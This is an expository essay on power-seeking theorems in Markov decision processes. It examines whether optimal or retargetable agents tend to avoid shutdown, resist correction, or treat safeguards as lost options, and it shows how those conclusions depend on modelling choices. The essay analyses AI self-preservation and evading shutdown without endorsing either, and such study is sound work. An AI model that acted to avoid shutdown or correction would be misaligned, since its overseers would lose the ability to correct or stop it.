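# Shutdown and Imposed Restrictions as Lost Options in Power-Seeking Theorems

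## Markov decision processes, options and POWER

Power-seeking theorems concern agents that choose their actions to maximise a numerical reward. They give conditions under which, for most ways of assigning that reward (most "reward functions"), the agent does best by keeping many options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the central results in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). The best-known application is to shutdown. An agent that has shut down can do nothing more, so under the theorems' conditions most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown.

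In the proofs, shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, whereas an agent under a restriction goes on acting. It is unclear whether the shutdown theorem carries over to restrictions, and the answer may differ from one kind to another. People often read the result as covering any limit on an agent, and the paper's introduction encourages this reading by remarking that a physically restrained person can pursue few goals and so has little power. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, also relies on the shutdown theorem, though it notes that the theorem concerns most reward functions, not all.

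Four common safeguards make useful test cases. An action filter blocks or replaces some of an agent's chosen actions before they take effect. A permission system makes some actions available only after a person or another system grants them. A rate limit caps how often the agent may take an action in a given period. Monitoring means observing the agent's behaviour, whether or not the observer responds to it.

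### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that moves step by step through a set of situations, called states. Turner and colleagues start from a *rewardless* MDP, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters must be included in the current state. They leave out the reward because their theorems describe what happens when the reward varies and the environment stays fixed.

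A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each state. The discount rate γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts for half, and a reward two steps away for a quarter. An agent with γ close to 1 cares about the distant future almost as much as about the present.

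Suppose a robot begins in a state called Start, where it can press its own off switch or walk to a workshop. From the workshop it can go out into a yard, but the yard door locks behind it.

| State | What the robot can do there | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to Off, or go to Workshop | Ordinary |
| Off | Remain | Terminal |
| Workshop | Remain, or go to Yard | Self-loop |
| Yard | Remain | Terminal |

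A self-loop state, which the papers call a 1-cycle, has at least one action that lets the agent stay there. In a terminal state, every action keeps the agent there. Every terminal state is therefore a self-loop state, but some self-loop states, such as Workshop, are not terminal. A state is reachable if the agent can enter it with positive probability under some policy. The robot can reach Off, Workshop and Yard from Start, but it can reach no other state from Off.

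The model treats Off and Yard identically. A robot locked in a yard is still running, and in ordinary speech nobody would call it shut down, but the two states differ in the graph only by name. The theorems depend on the robot being unable to leave a state, which is true of both.

### Options as visit distributions

In the theorems, an agent's options are visit distributions. A visit distribution is the discounted count of how often a policy visits each state, so counting these is finer-grained than counting the states the agent can reach. Alexander Turner, the lead author, warned in an interview on the podcast AXRP that "options" and "outcomes" have a precise technical sense in the paper.

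To compute one, follow a policy from a given state and add up the visits, with weight 1 for the present step, γ for the next, γ² for the one after, and so on. Where transitions involve chance, each visit also carries its probability. With γ = 1/2, the robot at Start has three visit distributions:

- one visit to Start and one to Off, if it presses the switch;
- one visit to Start and one to Workshop, if it walks to the workshop and stays;
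- one visit to Start, half a visit to Workshop and half a visit to Yard, if it goes straight through.

The visits add up to 2 in each case, and to 1/(1 − γ) in general. There are only three because the theorems work with policies that always take the same action in the same state, which rules out a policy of waiting ten steps in the workshop and then leaving. Starting from Off, every policy gives the same visit distribution. The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of the visits to each state times that state's reward.

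Some visit distributions are not the single best choice under any reward function. If the yard door did not lock, the robot could alternate between workshop and yard, which would add a visit distribution. But settling in whichever place has the higher reward would always do at least as well. Turner and colleagues call such distributions dominated, and several of their results ignore them.

Counting reachable states can miss differences in an agent's options, as Turner and colleagues show with a pair of graphs. In the smallest version, an agent passes through one of two rooms and then settles permanently in one of two yards. In the first building each room opens only onto its own yard, while in the second both rooms open onto both yards. The agent can reach the same states at the same times in both buildings, but it has two visit distributions in the first and four in the second. If the rewards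 lie in the left room and the right yard, the agent can collect both only in the second building. Turner and colleagues use the example to criticize *empowerment*, a rival measure of control from information theory, which in a deterministic world reduces to the logarithm of the number of observable states within reach.

This difference matters for safeguards because a rule that closed the two crossing doors would remove two of the agent's four options while leaving every room and yard reachable. Being able to "still get everywhere" therefore does not show that a restriction is harmless to the agent. Nor does every restriction necessarily leave the agent with a smaller set of options in the sense the theorems need, because two sets of options may not be comparable. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), finds that power gives no complete ordering even in finite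 decision trees.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues adopt the dispositional account of power, which defines it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, a reward function R represents a goal. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the maximum discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s, and it measures how well the agent can achieve that goal. Averaging the optimal value over many reward functions gives a first measure of power.

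This measure has two faults. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it already occupies, over which it has no control. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the total number of discounted visits does. The definition corrects both:

**POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]**

POWER averages over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the current step's reward, and the discounted visits that remain add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes that total 1, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards under the best policy for each reward function, on the same scale as the rewards.

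Let each state's reward be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. At Off, the robot collects the reward R(Off) at every step, so the optimal value is R(Off)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(Off) leaves γR(Off)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the scaling factor (1 − γ)/γ gives R(Off). Its average is 1/2, so the POWER of Off is 1/2 at every discount rate. The POWER of Yard is also 1/2, by the same calculation.

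In the workshop, the robot can stay where it is or go out to the yard and remain there. After the subtraction and scaling, these choices are worth R(Workshop) and R(Yard), and an optimal robot takes the larger. The two rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance that both fall below x is x², and the average of the larger, which is the POWER of Workshop, is 2/3. Each state's reward has the same average, so the extra 1/6 over Off's POWER of 1/2 comes entirely from having a choice.

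POWER at Start depends on γ. When γ is near 0, only the robot's next state matters, which is either Off or Workshop, and POWER is close to 2/3. As γ approaches 1, only the place where the robot finally settles matters. There are three such places, so POWER rises to 3/4, the average maximum of three draws. The difference in POWER between the two buildings with rooms and yards also depends on γ. At γ = 1/2, POWER at the entrance is 37/60 (about 0.62) with separate doors and 2/3 with crossing doors. This gap closes as γ approaches 1, because the room the agent passes through stops mattering.

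POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function, which can give odd results. Some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but no one would say that the person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore sketch a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent has five possible end states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average, one that knows of three end states gets 3/4, and one that knows of all five gets 5/6. Under this variant, an option that the agent has not discovered adds nothing to its power, and the same would be true of an option behind a safeguard.

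An action that leads to a state with higher POWER is also not always optimal. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could spend a step upgrading the device to reach that spot too. The upgrade slightly increases the person's power, but for most destinations it wastes time. The paper contains a small graph with this structure. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3, while the other leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. Proving that a restriction lowers an agent's POWER is therefore not enough to show that removing the restriction is optimal for most reward functions.

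### What "most reward functions" means

The figures of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on the uniform distribution. If the distribution instead puts all reward on Off, then Off has as much POWER as any state can have. Turner and colleagues permuted rewards among states to get a comparison that does not depend on a single choice of distribution.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with the video game Pac-Man, assigning 10 to death by a ghost, 5 to a cherry and 0 to an apple. There are six ways to assign the same numbers to the three places where the robot can settle, and a robot with γ close to 1 goes wherever the 10 is.

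| Off | Workshop | Yard | Where the robot settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Workshop |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Workshop |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Yard |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Yard |

Four of the six permutations favour leaving the switch alone. (Strictly, the definition shuffles the reward of Start as well. The robot leaves Start at once on any course, so this only repeats the tally with other numbers.)

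A claim holds for *most reward functions* if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the claimed side of the comparison as favour the other. Ties count for neither side, and an even split is enough. In the fifth row of the table, the robot must cross a workshop worth 0 to reach a yard worth 10, and if γ is below 1/2 it prefers the 5 it can have immediately at Off. Three permutations then favour each side, so the claim that most reward functions favour leaving the switch alone still holds by this definition. Turner and Tadepalli define stronger versions, in which one side must have at least *n* times as many permutations as the other. For the robot with γ close to 1, *n* is 2.

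In another respect the requirement is strong, because it must hold for every starting reward function. It also applies to distributions of reward functions, which is how the POWER of two states is compared. Shuffling does not change the independent uniform distribution, which treats all states alike, so for that distribution a "most" result becomes a plain inequality such as 1/2 < 2/3.

The count weights every permutation equally, so it does not predict which goals people will build into machines. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely in practice than others, and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calling the permutations "motivationally inert". He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2. The agent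 shuts itself down because it maximises the values it has, and the many rearrangements of those values that would have kept it running have no influence on it.

This seems right as an objection to predicting a known agent's behaviour from the count. Turner and colleagues make a narrower claim, that someone with no prior information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking where their conditions hold. Even this claim assumes that the permutations are about equally likely, which has to be justified from outside the mathematics. They also suggest that benign permutations may be hard to specify, which is an engineering claim that counting cannot settle.

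Turner has since become more sceptical of how much the early results matter. In a May 2023 note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post on the theorems, he stands by its narrow technical claims but calls the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", the project of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He objects that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does. He and Tadepalli explain in their paper that reward adjusts a network during training, and the trained system need not end up pursuing reward as its goal. Their later theorems therefore drop the assumption of optimality and consider only whether permuting the inputs to a decision procedure, such as the rewards, would change its choice. These theorems cover a wider range of agents, but they still count permutations, and a forecast would still require a probability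 for each one.

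## How the theorems derive shutdown avoidance

Turner and colleagues first prove a result about any two states, then extend it to any two actions, and finally compare the places where an agent can stay permanently. Shutdown appears only in this last step, as one of those places. Every proof works by swapping the rewards of some states and checking that the comparison reverses.

### Comparing two states

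The robot from the earlier example has one option at Off and two in the workshop, but neither set contains the other, because the robot cannot move between the workshop and Off. Turner and colleagues compare such sets by relabelling states. One set of options *contains a copy* of another if swapping certain pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. Swapping Off with Workshop turns "remain at Off" into "remain in the workshop", so the workshop's options contain a copy of Off's.

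Under Proposition 6.6, if the visit distributions available from state *s* contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from state *s′*, then *s* has at least as much POWER as *s′* for most distributions of bounded rewards, at every discount rate. Because "most" allows an even split, *s′* could also have at least as much POWER as *s* for most distributions. The proposition rules this out if *s* also offers a non-dominated option outside the copy.

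The proof takes any reward function that favours Off and swaps the rewards of Off and Workshop. In the table, POWER is the best future reward for that one reward function, on the scale introduced earlier.

| Rewards | Off | Workshop | Yard | POWER of Off | POWER of Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Off and Workshop swapped | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The reversal doesn't depend on these particular numbers. After the swap, the robot can follow the copied plan to earn in the workshop whatever it could earn at Off before, so the workshop's new value is at least Off's old value (8 ≥ 8). Before the swap, the robot could already earn in the workshop whatever it can earn at Off afterwards, so Off's new value is at most the workshop's old value (2 ≤ 6). Therefore, if Off had the higher value before the swap, the workshop must have the higher value after it.

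Swapping never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each reward function that favours Off has its own partner that favours the workshop. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the workshop as favour Off. The yard adds reward functions that favour the workshop but have no partner that favours Off. For example, a reward function that assigns 5 to Off, 2 to the workshop and 8 to the yard favours the workshop both before and after the swap.

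Even if most reward functions give B more POWER than A, and most give C more POWER than B, it may not be true that most rank all three in that order. The two majorities may not contain the same reward functions.

### Comparing two actions

Proposition 6.9 applies the same idea to a choice between two actions in one state, comparing the visit distributions of policies that take each action. At Start, pressing the switch gives the robot one option, and walking to the workshop gives it two. Swapping Off and Workshop turns the first option into one of the other two, so the options from walking include a copy of the option from pressing. Turner and colleagues draw two conclusions from this, each with its own condition on what the agent can reach.

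The first conclusion is that walking leads to at least as much POWER as pressing the switch for most reward distributions. This conclusion requires that the agent cannot return to the original state after taking the lesser action, here pressing the switch. If the robot could get back to Start from Off, it could then walk to the workshop, so Off would offer everything that walking offers and more. An agent under a standing safeguard that it can later remove does not meet this condition.

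The second conclusion, that walking is optimal for most reward functions, requires that the agent have no third way to reach the states the two actions lead to. Suppose a second route led to the workshop through a gallery, with rewards of 10 at Off, 11 in the gallery and 0 elsewhere. At γ = 0.9 the robot presses the switch. After the swap, the workshop is worth 10, but the best plan is to go there through the gallery and collect the 11 on the way. Walking straight to the workshop isn't optimal in either case, so the swap doesn't turn this reward function into one for which the direct walk is optimal.

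The original robot satisfies both conditions, and both conclusions hold for it at every discount rate. Few environments satisfy both conditions. If the robot had to cross a corridor before reaching the workshop, every option that began with walking would include a visit to the corridor. No relabelling could then turn "go to Off at once and remain" into one of those options, so the proposition would not apply. Turner and colleagues describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy.

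The paper also uses the proposition to suggest that, in a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break the vase *immediately*, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. A policy that breaks the vase an hour later is consistent with this.

### Where shutdown enters

The corridor no longer matters if the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. Its options are then *recurrent state distributions*, which give the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. A robot that crosses the corridor and settles in the workshop has a share of 1 in the workshop and 0 everywhere else, including the corridor.

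Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these distributions, D and D′, which the agent can bring about from the same starting state. It has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′.
- No other non-dominated distribution spends time in any state that D or D′ uses.

Like the earlier ban on third routes, the second condition ensures that a swap leaves the agent's remaining alternatives unchanged. When both conditions hold, most reward functions favour D, in the sense that the best long-run average reward lies in D at least as often as in D′.

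Corollary 6.14 follows from a particular choice of D′ and D. D′ contains only "settle in this self-loop state", and D contains everything else the agent could do in the long run. If the agent can be sure of settling in at least one other self-loop state, D contains a copy of D′. No distributions are left over, so the second condition holds automatically. Agents that maximise average reward therefore tend not to end up in any given self-loop state. If there is a third such state, the opposite claim is false.

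Turner and colleagues remark that an agent's task model "often represents agent shutdown with terminal states". A terminal state is a self-loop state, so by the corollary most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so to end up elsewhere it must avoid entering it.

This last step, from "tends not to stay" to "tends not to enter", works only if the agent cannot leave the self-loop state. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. For most reward functions, the robot will not idle there for ever, but it may cross the spot or pause there.

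Suppose an agent can settle in any of ten self-loop states, one of which is shutdown, and the states' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for 1 reward function in 10. The same is true of each of the other nine states, so the corollary would also imply that the agent tends not to settle at a charging dock, if that were one of them. Shutdown is usually not the best state because it is being compared with nine others, and that ratio depends on the modeller's decision to represent shutdown as one state.

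Turner and colleagues go beyond the corollary when they discuss its significance, writing that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The agent in the graph only chooses whether to enter a state, and the graph includes no one for it to stop. Deriving resistance would require a model that includes someone who can deactivate the agent and a means by which the agent could interfere.

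In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner goes further and infers that an intelligent agent would very probably resist *correction*, partly from the separate premise that most agent goals conflict with human ones. But a corrected agent is still running and may have many options left, so the terminal-state argument does not cover correction unless the model also treats it as a terminal state. These modelling decisions matter beyond the 2021 paper because, as Thorstad observes, most other power-seeking theorems, including a later one by Krakovna and Kramar, build on the same model.

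### The one-way street

Theorem 6.13 concerns where an agent ends up and does not settle which action it takes next. Ofer, a commenter who debated the theorems with Turner online, illustrated this with a car on a one-way street. The street has five self-loop states in a row. In each of the first four, the car can stay or move on to the next. The fifth is the end of the street and stands for shutdown.

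The table gives the figures for an average-reward agent with independent uniform rewards, placed in each state in turn.

| State | POWER | Chance that moving on is best | Chance that this state has the highest reward of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1/2 | No choice | 1/5 |

At the first state, staying keeps POWER at 5/6, while moving on lowers it to 4/5 and brings the car closer to shutdown. Yet moving on is best for four-fifths of reward functions. The second and third states follow the same pattern, and at the fourth, each choice is best for half of them. This looked like a counterexample to the paper's main claim that optimal policies tend to seek power, and Ofer asked which of the theorem's conditions the street did not meet.

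Turner replied that the street supports the theorem as a claim about where the car finally settles. Most reward functions favour the set of the first four states over the set containing only the last, even though the car tends to move forward at any given point. A claim about the next action also requires that the long-run options after one action not overlap with those after the other. On the street they overlap almost entirely, because the car can still settle in any of the five states after staying at the first, and in any of the last four after moving on.

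Turner conceded that the paper had not stated this principle. The current version states it for what it calls a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. There, the action leading to the larger set tends to be average-optimal and to lead to more POWER. Ofer complained more broadly that the paper lacked a reasonably simple description of the environments it covers, and Turner agreed that the conditions needed a clearer explanation.

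The reply works for shutdown. Turner said he had concentrated on survival because being dead by definition rules out every other way of continuing, so the two sets of options do not overlap. The conclusion holds even if the agent can delay pressing the switch. An agent that maximises average reward loses nothing by waiting, so walking away is optimal for every reward function, while pressing now is optimal only when Off is the best end state. The argument from definition does not extend to restrictions, because a restricted agent can often reach many of the same end states as an unrestricted one.

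The exchange also limits what we can infer from watching an agent. The car takes several steps towards shutdown under most reward functions, but reaches it under only one in five. A single step towards or away from shutdown is therefore poor evidence of whether the agent is willing to be shut down.

### What the 2021 results leave out

Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies in fully observable finite MDPs. They point out that most real tasks are only partially observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but caution that they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power.

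Theorem 6.13 covers only agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to a discount rate of γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work a similar result for the probability that an action is optimal.

They also acknowledge that irregular randomness can break the symmetry that Theorem 6.13 needs. Suppose a robot can press its off switch or drop down one of two chutes. The left chute lands it in the left room 70% of the time and in the right room otherwise, and the right chute reverses these odds. The robot stays where it lands. Pressing the switch always leads to Off, and no relabelling can turn a certain outcome into a 70:30 gamble, so the chutes do not contain a copy of the switch.

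Here the condition fails, and so does the conclusion. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 can be assigned to Off and the two rooms in three ways. If Off has the 0, the robot uses a chute. If either room has the 0, Off is worth 1 for certain and the better chute only 0.7, so the robot shuts itself down. Shutdown is therefore optimal in two of the three arrangements, and it is no longer true that avoiding it is optimal for "most reward functions". With independent uniform rewards, shutdown is best about 43% of the time, compared with 33% if the robot could choose its room. Having more places to end up does not guarantee the result if the agent cannot reliably choose among them.

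### Replacing optimality with retargetability

The swapping argument doesn't depend on the agent picking the best option, so Turner and Tadepalli's later theorems don't need to assume optimality. Suppose a decision procedure selects from two sets of outcomes, A and B. It is *retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation, applied to any parameters under which it favours A, makes it favour B instead. The same pairing of each case with its swapped partner then shows that the procedure favours B for most parameters.

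If *n* different permutations have this effect and never produce the same result twice, at least *n* times as many arrangements favour B as favour A. In the example with ten end states, *n* is 9. This bound confirmed a conjecture from the 2021 paper that larger sets of options create stronger tendencies.

Turner and Tadepalli test several decision rules on the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 in their Pac-Man example. The table shows how many of the six make survival more likely and how many make death more likely.

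| How the agent chooses an outcome | Survival more likely | Even | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest reward | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random, strongly weighted towards higher rewards | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random, ignoring rewards | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks the *worst* outcome survives as often as one that seeks the best. An agent that ignores its rewards and picks an outcome at random favours survival in all six cases, since two of the three outcomes involve staying alive. Because the theorem covers such a wide range of agents, it gives little insight into their motives. The random agent, for example, "tends to seek power" in Turner and Tadepalli's sense but has no reason to avoid death.

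The result also depends on what the parameters describe. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. They imagine that all of the player's five possible first actions are fatal except climbing down a ladder. If rewards belong to actions, and the agent takes whichever first action has the highest reward, at least four times as many ways of arranging the rewards favour a fatal action as favour the ladder, so the agent tends to die. If rewards belong to the situations that the agent eventually reaches, most arrangements favour the ladder, so the agent tends to survive.

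For trained agents, retargetability is a property of the training process and depends on how well that process explores. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards for the items a player holds at the end of an episode. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so no change to these rewards can redirect it to other rooms. They contrast it with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If that algorithm trains a player to stay in the first room, the key there must carry a higher reward than the sword. Swapping the two rewards then makes the player leave to get the sword.

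From this they speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and will, for most reward settings, produce agents that seek power. The speculation assumes, without proof, that changing the reward changes a trained agent's goals.

The same game is also partially observable, since the player sees only the current screen. Turner and Tadepalli attach rewards to screens instead of to underlying states and look at the screen after 1,000 steps. The player can reach far more final screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it, so for most reward functions, an agent that aims for the highest-reward final screen leaves the room. The argument holds even though the agent does not know the full state. Their general theorem does not assume a finite environment, but they do not see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. They add that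 their results give no cause for concern if an agent's goals match human interests, and apply only if its decisions are retargetable.

*Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, a post that extends the counting argument to whole histories of observations, models death without a terminal state. In its example, an agent can flip pixels on a screen. If it flips the first pixel at the outset, it is "dead" in the sense that none of its later actions affects what it observes, though it may go on acting indefinitely. Only one history is then possible. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps its influence. With ten yes-or-no choices left, it could still bring about any of 1,024 histories, at least one of which probably has a higher value than the single history it would get by flipping the first pixel.

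## Other ways of writing shutdown into the model

A model that treats shutdown as a terminal state must still specify what reward the agent receives there. In Turner and colleagues' model, the robot keeps receiving the reward of the Off state forever. This is an odd way to model a machine that is off, but it keeps the total of discounted visits the same whether or not the robot shuts down. Adding 1 to the reward of every state therefore raises the value of every policy equally and doesn't change the robot's choices.

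Other papers model shutdown as a state that gives reward once, a state that gives no reward, or a set of states. Depending on this choice, the share of reward functions that favour shutdown can range from almost none to almost all.

### One payment or many

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) let the agent visit the terminal state and collect its reward only once. They wanted to know whether the counting results still hold after training, which shapes an agent's goals rather than picking them at random from all reward functions.

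They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the training reward. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both belong to the set. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

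The agent then enters a state that it never visited in training. One action there leads with certainty to a terminal state, which represents shutdown, and every other action leads elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar make five further assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- Training selects a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set.
- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training.
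- The discount rate is high enough for at least one suitable recurrent state to exist.

A *recurrent state* is one to which some policy keeps returning, and a self-loop state is the simplest case. A recurrent state is suitable if the agent's discounted visits to it, counted from the next step, add up to more than 1, because the agent visits shutdown exactly once. At γ = 0.9, the total is 10 for a self-loop state one step away and falls by 10% with each extra step, so a self-loop state is suitable if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. At γ = 1/2, only self-loop states one step away are suitable.

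The proof again swaps rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, Off is worth 9, and the workshop, one step away, is worth 0.5. Shutting down earns 9 and staying in the workshop earns 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the robot shuts down. After the swap, shutting down earns 0.5 and staying in the workshop earns 90. In general, a one-time reward can beat a repeated one only if it is larger. Swapping the two lets the agent collect the larger reward repeatedly, so shutdown becomes the worse choice.

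With *n* suitable recurrent states there are *n* such swaps, so by Turner and Tadepalli's counting result at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals avoid shutdown. With nine suitable states, that is at least 90%. Because Krakovna and Kramar assume the goal is drawn uniformly at random from this set, the fraction is also a probability, unlike Turner and colleagues' counts. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among the simplifications they would like future work to examine.

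The argument also works only if each swapped goal remains compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar reason that it does, since the swap changes only rewards that the agent never received in training. But an action the agent passed over in training might have led into the new region, because their assumption rules out travel only from the new region to the old one. Moving a large reward into the new region could then make that action the best one, and the swapped goal would no longer fit the agent's behaviour.

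The difference between receiving Off's reward once and receiving it at every step is easiest to see when shutdown has a single alternative. Suppose the robot at Start chooses between Off and a workshop with no exit, with γ = 0.9 and independent uniform rewards. If Off gives its reward at every step, the two choices are symmetrical. If Off gives its reward once, shutdown is best only when R(Off) is greater than 10 × R(Workshop). The table shows the share of reward functions for which shutdown is best.

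| Range of rewards | Off pays at every step | Off pays once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 5% |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 to 0 | 50% | 95% |

The robot receives the reward for Off once and the reward for the workshop ten times. If rewards are between 0 and 1, it shuts down only when the workshop's reward is less than a tenth of Off's, which happens 5% of the time. If rewards are between −1 and 0, it shuts down unless Off's reward is more than ten times as bad as the workshop's.

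For *n* = 1, Krakovna and Kramar's bound is that at least half of goals avoid shutdown. The actual share is 95% when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but only 5% when they lie between −1 and 0, a range their assumptions exclude. The swap fails when rewards are negative. For example, if Off is worth −5 and the workshop −2, the robot's total reward is −5 for shutting down and −20 for staying on. Swapping the two values changes these totals to −2 and −50, so the robot shuts down in both cases.

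The conclusion therefore depends largely on the ban on negative rewards, and training may provide no evidence for that ban. If training never passes through a terminal state, subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the best action in every training state unchanged. A goal with rewards between 0 and 1 then fits the training exactly as well as its shifted copy. For the robot, most of the original goals favour staying on, while most of the shifted copies favour shutdown.

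### Shutdown as a reward of zero

Agents that seek their own death had already appeared in work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward while weighing every computable hypothesis about its environment. Under some of these hypotheses, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state that it cannot leave and in which it receives a reward of 0 at every step.

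Then, if no reward is negative and some action has positive value, an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to kill it. If every reward is negative, the agent takes such an action as soon as one is available. For the robot, this means shutdown is best for almost no reward function with values between 0 and 1, and for almost every one with values between −1 and 0.

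Krakovna and Kramar's model approaches this one as γ approaches 1, because a single reward matters less and less compared with an unlimited number of them. At γ = 0.99, the 5% and 95% in the table become 0.5% and 99.5%.

The reward of death is fixed at 0, so no permutation can move a high reward there and the swapping argument does not apply. A designer can remove the dependence on the sign of the rewards by giving the death state an explicit reward that shifts along with the others. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this dependence instead, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, which might act as a tripwire against runaway self-improvement. They concede that an agent looking for a way to destroy itself is also a safety risk.

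Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that the missing probability has much to do with death. A hypothesis may just stop making predictions, leaving the agent ignorant of what comes next. Anyone who interprets the missing probability as death must also assign a value to histories that end.

One of their examples has a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that has an even chance each time of ending the history and otherwise gives a reward of 2. With successive rewards weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, if a history gets zero reward once it ends. That zero is a modelling decision, and the risky policy would be better if the designer instead assigned an ended history more than 1/2 for each remaining step.

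An agent that has to learn about its environment also has trouble learning how likely shutdown is, because it never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that each time AIXI survives a real risk, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe. Its estimate of the danger on the path it follows eventually falls to zero, whatever the true danger. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, but only because it never jumps. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already knows the environment. The problem is smaller for restrictions, because an agent can observe that a filter has blocked its action, carry on, and learn how often this happens.

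### Shutdown as many states

In all of these versions, shutdown is a single state. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) replaces it with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Within it, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. In his later paper, he suggests that the states could stand for harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options outside, so by Turner and colleagues' reasoning most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

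In the earlier example with ten self-loop states, shutdown was best for 10% of reward functions. If the modeller instead represents shutdown as nine connected states and lets the agent remain in any of them, the figure rises to 50%. With 91 such states it rises to 91%, even though the situation being modelled is the same in all three cases.

The result is the same when measured by POWER. For uniform rewards between 0 and 1 and γ close to 1, an agent with all nine outside states still open has a POWER of 0.9. In a Dreamland of 91 states its POWER is 91/92, or about 0.99, whereas in a single Off state it is 1/2. By the formal definition, an agent that enters Dreamland permanently has gained power.

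Thorstad poses a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, since designers need only tell agents about Dreamland. They might instead reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply, but he thinks it abandons the counting argument. If replacing one shutdown state with a large network would hardly change an agent's behaviour, then we could never have inferred much about that behaviour from the fact that shutdown was one state.

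A defender can make the reply about similar states more exact, and keep the counting argument, by counting kinds of outcome instead of states. If rewards depend on features of the world, and all 91 states in Dreamland share the features that matter, then those states share a single reward, and going in is best for 1 reward function in 10, as before.

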